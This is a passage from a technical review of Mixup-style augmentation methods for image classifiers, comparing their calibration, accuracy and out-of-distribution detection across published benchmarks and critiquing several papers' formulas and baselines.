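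AugRevise beats standard training by less than a point here. The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 80.4% to 83.7% and accuracy from 77.3% to 82.1%. On full ImageNet, AUROC rose from 83.0% to 84.8%.

RegMixup's results depend strongly on α. The supplement's sweep on ImageNet-200, set beside the earlier one for Mixup alone, gives these AUROCs in percent:

| α | Mixup alone | RegMixup | AugRevise, mixing part only |
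|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 87.3 |
| 1 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

At α = 10, training on clean images as well as blends raises AUROC by 5 points. This supports the earlier suggestion that clean images make strong mixing safe. The result at α = 0.2 is puzzling, because RegMixup at that setting trains on clean images and mostly light blends, and training on either alone gives an AUROC of about 87%. I would want that run repeated before concluding that RegMixup is harmful at small α.

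Fine-tuning an existing second-version ResNet-50 with AugRevise takes less compute than training from scratch. Ten epochs of fine-tuning brought the model to 84.6% AUROC and 79.9% accuracy, while 100 epochs of training from scratch gave 84.8% and 77.7%.

### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Earlier benchmark results seemed to favour augmentation. *OpenOOD* (2022) ranked data augmentation as the most effective type of detection method and named PixMix and CutMix among the good examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, again concluded that augmentation helps. (The lead author is the Zhang who also led the work on MixOE.)

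The 2023 conclusion conflicts less with Xiong and colleagues than it appears to, because the six augmentations behind it include RegMixup but neither plain Mixup nor CutMix. The other five keep hard labels. AugMix did best. On ImageNet, it raised AUROC for the harder unknown images from 76.0% to 77.5% with confidence as the score, and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's features.

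On ImageNet-200, RegMixup raised average AUROC by 0.7 points with confidence as the score but lowered it by 2.1 points with ASH. The 2022 edition, which reported the favourable CutMix result, tested mostly small datasets and trained each network only once.

Zhang and colleagues were also puzzled that torchvision's transformers, with about 81% accuracy, detected unknown classes no better than a ResNet-50 with 76%. They suspected that the detection scores suit convolutional networks better. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the training recipe is part of the reason. AugDelete raised the maximum-logit AUROC of ViT-B/16 from 75.9% to 85.9% and that of Swin-T from 80.2% to 86.0%, putting both above the first-version ResNet-50.

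### An audit of 56 ResNet-50 networks

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest audit so far. It tested 56 released ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, with 21 detection scores and eight sets of unknown images. The table gives accuracy in percent, ECE in points and average AUROC in percent for six of the networks. Supervised contrastive training pulls together the features of images from the same class.

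| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 2.9 | 88.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4 | 6.5 | 79.0 |

The Mixup network's ECE is far higher than the 1 to 7 points that other studies found for Mixup on ImageNet. The network is almost certainly underconfident, because overconfidence of that size would require a mean confidence of about 98%. A large α is one possible cause, as in the ImageNet experiments of Carratino and colleagues.

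All 56 networks share an architecture and a training set, so neither can explain the differences between them. But each row is a single trained network whose recipe may also differ in training length, learning rate or other settings, so the comparison can't show how much of the Mixup network's 4.8-point deficit comes from Mixup. The contrastive network was trained without mixed labels and had the lowest AUROC in the table. Users can still learn from an audit like this how a particular released model behaves, and it can show that a laboratory finding also occurs at full scale.

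Across all 56 models, out-of-distribution detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and declined very slightly above it. The interaction between network and score explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did alone. Krumpl and colleagues report that Mixup, CutMix and torchvision's second recipe compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, and that scores based on distances or feature statistics degrade less.

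They therefore recommend such scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, for heavily regularised networks. However, nearest-neighbour distance is worse than plain confidence at catching mistakes on known classes. Averaged over the networks, it ranked correct predictions above wrong ones only 63% of the time, compared with 85% for plain confidence. Users of a network trained with Mixup may therefore need one score to reject unknown classes and another to flag likely errors.

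## Trials of mixing methods redesigned for calibration

Several groups have kept the blended images and changed another part of Mixup to improve calibration. Earlier sections covered CAMixup, mixup inference in training, RegMixup and AugRevise. The methods below change which images get mixed, what label the blend gets, or how the loss uses it. All improved calibration in their developers' own tests. The gains shrink after temperature scaling or when ordinary Mixup gets a better α, and a retest of RankMixup reproduced little of its reported advantage.

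### Mixing similar images more strongly

Since mixing similar images gave better calibration than mixing distant ones, *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* proposes Similarity Kernel (SK) Mixup. It still mixes every pair, because dropping the distant ones would make the blends less varied, but it mixes similar images more strongly. For each pair it draws λ from Beta(τ, τ), where

$$\tau = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{d-1}{2w^2}\Bigr)$$

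Here d is the squared distance between the two images' features, divided by the average for the batch, and w is a width, usually 0.25. A pair at 80% of the average squared distance gets τ ≈ 5, so the larger label share averages 0.62. A pair at 120% gets τ ≈ 0.2, and the larger share averages 0.90.

The paper backs this rule with a test on 10,000 blends. The further apart the two source images were, the less often a standard network assigned the blend to either of their classes. It also states a theorem that the chance of a wrong label is at least

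$$\min(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)\times\frac{\text{distance between the two classes}}{\text{largest distance between any two inputs}}$$

This cannot hold in general. If the true class changes exactly halfway between two groups of images, the class with the larger share of the mix is always correct, however far apart the groups are. The case for SK Mixup therefore depends on the experiments.

The table compares it with ordinary Mixup on ResNet-34. Each cell gives accuracy, raw ECE in points and log loss.

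| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | 95.97%, 12.30, 0.26 | 78.11%, 11.92, 0.96 |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 95.37%, 2.02, 0.18 | 76.01%, 3.06, 0.94 |
| SK Mixup, w = 0.2 | 96.29%, 1.81, 0.16 | 78.13%, 2.72, 0.86 |
| SK Mixup, w = 1 | 96.25%, 5.9, 0.19 | 78.51%, 8.73, 0.90 |

Compared with ordinary Mixup at α = 1, SK Mixup seems to cut ECE by about 10 points. Compared with α = 0.1, the improvement is only 0.2 to 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. The accuracy gain is more robust, since SK Mixup reaches a low ECE without the loss of accuracy that ordinary Mixup requires.

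The last row is puzzling. At w = 1 the distances have little effect (τ is 1.1 and 0.9 for the two pairs above), so the method should behave much like Mixup at α = 1, but its ECE on CIFAR-10 was less than half of Mixup's. Some other difference between the two training programs may account for part of the improvement.

With ResNet-101, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.47 points for SK Mixup and 0.58 for standard training on CIFAR-10, 1.11 and 1.82 on CIFAR-100, and 1.06 and 1.62 on Tiny-ImageNet. The differences on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are well beyond the variation between runs.

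On corrupted images, SK Mixup had a raw ECE of 6.87 points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.90 on CIFAR-100-C, roughly half of Mixup's 14.25 and 17.73. The paper doesn't report ECE on these sets after a correction fitted on clean images, so part of the difference could be an offset that such a correction would remove. SK Mixup had no advantage on ImageNet-R, where a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 19.9 points with SK Mixup and 19.2 with Mixup.

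### Pairing easy images with hard ones

FixMatch, a common semi-supervised method, trains a network only on those of its own pseudo-labels whose confidence passes a threshold. Its variant FlexMatch adapts the threshold, and another variant, SoftMatch, weights the images. In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that FixMatch and FlexMatch predictions above 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time on CIFAR-100. Random mixing could spread such errors, because it can blend two images that both have wrong pseudo-labels.

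CalibrateMix chooses which images to mix by their margin, which is the logit of an image's label minus the largest other logit, averaged over training. An unlabelled image with logits of 9 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf" has a margin of 7, and one with logits of 6 and 5 has a margin of 1. Images with margins above the batch median count as easy and the rest as hard. CalibrateMix mixes easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones. If it blends 70% of a labelled cat image with 30% of the second unlabelled image, at most 30% of the mixed label can be wrong.

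On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, ECE fell from 9.44 to 8.45 points with FixMatch, from 10.45 to 9.76 with FlexMatch and from 9.88 to 7.56 with SoftMatch. Error rates changed by less than 0.2 points. The gains were about 2 points on WebVision, a large set of web photographs with unreliable labels.

Rahman and colleagues tested random mixing only on the smaller datasets (both CIFAR sets, SVHN and STL-10). It raised ECE in 11 of 30 comparisons against no mixing, and seven of those 11 came from the 12 settings with only four labelled images per class. The worst case was SoftMatch on STL-10, where random mixing raised ECE from 13.2 to 21.7 points and the error rate from 20.9% to 28.7%. With CalibrateMix instead, ECE was 12.4 points and the error rate was 15.2%.

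CalibrateMix had a lower ECE than random mixing in 26 of the 30 comparisons. But label smoothing, which is much simpler, beat CalibrateMix in all three SoftMatch settings on CIFAR-100. With 25 labels per class, the ECE was 7.9 points with label smoothing, 13.9 with CalibrateMix, and 6.3 with the two combined.

CalibrateMix also picks partners from the 5% least similar images, whereas SK Mixup favors similar ones. Dropping this step made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 (23.3 points against 23.1). On STL-10, dropping it raised ECE from 12.4 to 16.8, with a standard deviation of 4. The two papers therefore conflict less than their opposite rules suggest.

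Rahman and colleagues report raw ECE. The networks are badly overconfident, so temperature scaling would probably remove much of the error, but fitting the temperature requires labelled images, which are scarce in this setting. With four labels per class, CIFAR-100 has only 400 labelled images. Raw ECE is therefore more relevant here than in ordinary training.

### Generating images between two classes

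*Beyond One-Hot Labels*, by Luo and colleagues, replaces overlaid photographs with generated images. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, receives a mixed class instruction such as 60% cat and 40% dog. Starting from the same noise, it can produce a cat, a dog and a series of plausible animals in between. Luo and colleagues call this semantic mixing.

The instruction is a poor label, because the picture may change abruptly from cat to dog at some mixing ratio. They therefore relabel each picture with features from CLIP. They project the features onto the line between the average cat and the average dog, which gives a position v (0 at the average dog and 1 at the average cat), and set the cat's share to

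$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(v-1/2)}}$$

At s = 4, a picture three quarters of the way to "cat" gets a share of 0.73, and one that matches the average cat gets 0.88. At s = 2.3, the value for CIFAR-100, a picture that matches the average cat gets only 0.76.

The constant s therefore works like a temperature built into the labels. Luo and colleagues chose it using held-out images, and in their figures overconfidence grows and underconfidence shrinks as s rises. After temperature scaling, calibration error stayed low at every s. Semantic mixing's good raw ECE partly reflects this tuning, so recalibrated ECE is the fairer comparison.

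Training also uses squared error instead of the usual log loss on the generated images. Suppose two similar pictures have cat shares of 0.9 and 0.6, but the network cannot separate its two outputs by more than 0.15. Log loss is lowest at about 0.84 and 0.69, which fits the sharper label better and leaves the network slightly overconfident. Squared error is lowest at 0.825 and 0.675, equally far from both labels. Luo and colleagues prove that squared error always misses the two labels by the same amount, and that log loss fits the sharper label better whenever the limit prevents an exact fit. The second claim fails if the network cannot distinguish the pictures at all, because both losses then give 0.75.

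The table shows how much each part matters for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Mixed images and loss | ECE, raw → after temperature scaling |
|---|---|
| Mixup, log loss | 8.68 → 2.14 |
| Mixup, squared error | 2.49 → 2.49 |
| Generated, log loss | 2.47 → 2.47 |
| Generated, squared error, original labels | 5.20 → 3.33 |
| Generated, squared error, new labels | 1.29 → 1.29 |

Changing only the loss removed most of ordinary Mixup's raw ECE but did not help after temperature scaling. The full method had the lowest ECE after scaling, by 0.85 points.

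Across two ResNets and three datasets, recalibrated ECE was 0.54 to 1.46 points with semantic mixing and 0.92 to 3.50 with standard training. (The two ResNets have identical ECE and AdaECE on CIFAR-10, which may be a copying error.) Luo and colleagues also ran a shorter version that processes no more images per epoch than standard training. On CIFAR-10, its recalibrated ECE was 0.41 points, compared with 0.97 for standard training, but its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.8% for the full version and 95.4% for standard training. So the calibration gain does not depend on extra training, but the accuracy gain apparently does.

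Semantic mixing improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 91.8% against 86.7% for standard training. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and Tiny-ImageNet as the unknown one, the two methods were almost equal, at 80.5% and 80.1%.

### Ranking the confidences

Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, drop the mixed label altogether. The network trains on clean images with one-hot labels, and an added loss uses the blends only to encourage lower confidence on a blend than on the clean image. The simpler version of this loss is

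$$\text{loss}_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{confidence on blend} - \text{confidence on clean image} + m\bigr)$$

The margin m is 2 on the CIFAR sets. The printed formula compares probabilities, which can never differ by 2, so the loss would never reach zero and raising m further would not affect training. But raising m from 2 to 5 increased ECE on CIFAR-10 from 1.01 to 13.13 points, so the code probably compares logits. If the largest logit is 8 on the clean image and 7 on the blend, the loss is 1, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 2.

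The second version ranks several blends by their share of the original image:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_q c_q/\log_2(q+1)}{\sum_q \lambda_q/\log_2(q+1)}$$

The clean image comes first (λ₁ = 1), and c_q is the confidence on the image in position q. This formula also seems not to do what Noh and colleagues intend. Unless their code differs from it, the loss rewards overconfidence on blends. For blends with λ = 0.8 and 0.6, confidences of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0, but full confidence on all three images gives a lower loss, −0.18.

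This second version nevertheless had a lower recalibrated ECE than standard training for both ResNets on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. It was less accurate than ordinary Mixup in five of the six cases, and accuracy is much of the reason for mixing. It also raised AUROC over standard training by 0.5 to 3 points in six detection tests.

The largest raw gains came on unbalanced data. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, ECE was 20.5 points with standard training, 19.2 with Mixup and 2.0 with the simpler ranking loss. Noh and colleagues give no temperature-scaled figures for that test.

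*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* reports results from retraining RankMixup with its released code and settings. The table gives ECE in percentage points for ResNet-101, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Standard, original paper | RankMixup, original paper | Standard, retest | RankMixup, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 → 0.92 | 3.24 → 0.65 | 4.30 → 0.58 | 2.87 → 0.70 |
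| CIFAR-100 | 12.94 → 2.63 | 3.49 → 1.10 | 14.33 → 1.82 | 11.69 → 2.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.50 → 3.50 | 1.57 → 1.57 | 4.03 → 1.62 | 13.85 → 1.48 |

In the retest, RankMixup lost most of its advantage in raw ECE on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, its raw ECE was far worse and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6. After temperature scaling, its ECE was slightly worse than that of standard training on both CIFAR datasets and slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers who ran the retest had developed a competing method, but they had no obvious reason to favour standard training.

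### Mixing class directions in continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns new classes in stages and tends to forget the old ones. *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives each class a fixed direction in feature space and trains the features of that class's images to point that way. It blends images as usual, but the target for a blend lies on the arc between the two class directions. With ten evenly spread directions of length 1, the straight-line midpoint of any two has length 0.67, while a point on the arc keeps length 1.

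Dang and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy and less forgetting. They did not compare against ordinary Mixup, because it mainly affects the classifier, which they train separately, or against temperature scaling, because it only adjusts confidence. A comparison with temperature scaling would still have been useful, since a user could fit a temperature to the final classifier.

### Which gains hold up

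The table shows what the main experiments on the other four methods cover.

| Method | Ordinary Mixup baseline | Recalibrated ECE | Shifted images | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Mixup | α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Raw ECE only | No |
| CalibrateMix | One setting, small datasets only | No | No | No |
| Semantic mixing | α = 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RankMixup | α = 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |

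Noh and colleagues tuned α for RankMixup but not for Mixup, and Luo and colleagues reused those Mixup results. The ResNet-50 trained with Mixup on CIFAR-100 was still overconfident, so a larger α would probably have lowered its raw ECE of 8.68 points without a trade-off. The Mixup baseline in both papers is therefore weaker than it needed to be.

The fitted temperatures in the two papers, which already looked doubtful on Tiny-ImageNet, may also be too coarse. All the temperatures Luo and colleagues list are multiples of 0.1. With two classes, raising T from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers a confidence of 80% to 78%. Errors of that size could hide or create many of the differences between methods.

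Other redesigns did little better than RankMixup when a different group trained them. In the ResNet-101 retest, RegMixup and a version of mixup inference in training both had higher recalibrated ECE than standard training on the CIFAR sets, but lower on Tiny-ImageNet. Pinto and colleagues found that RegMixup beat standard training in every out-of-distribution detection comparison, but in Noh and colleagues' experiments it did worse in four of six. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and SVHN as the unknown one, its AUROC was 83.2%, against 92.1% for standard training.

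Of the remaining methods, SK Mixup and semantic mixing have the best evidence, because both lowered ECE after temperature scaling. But only their developers have reported those gains, and semantic mixing requires an image generator and CLIP. CalibrateMix's pairing rule looks useful when labels are very scarce, though label smoothing is worth trying first.

An independent test would train all the methods with one recipe and give ordinary Mixup as much tuning as its rivals. It would fit temperatures on a fine scale, using images not used to choose settings, and report accuracy and log loss beside ECE. It should then test the same networks on corrupted images, keeping the temperature fitted on clean images, and score unknown classes in more than one way. An epoch on CIFAR took 17 seconds with Mixup, 28 with SK Mixup and 78 with RankMixup. Four ordinary Mixup networks could therefore be trained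 in the time needed for one RankMixup network, so the comparison should include an ensemble of four with its own fitted temperature.
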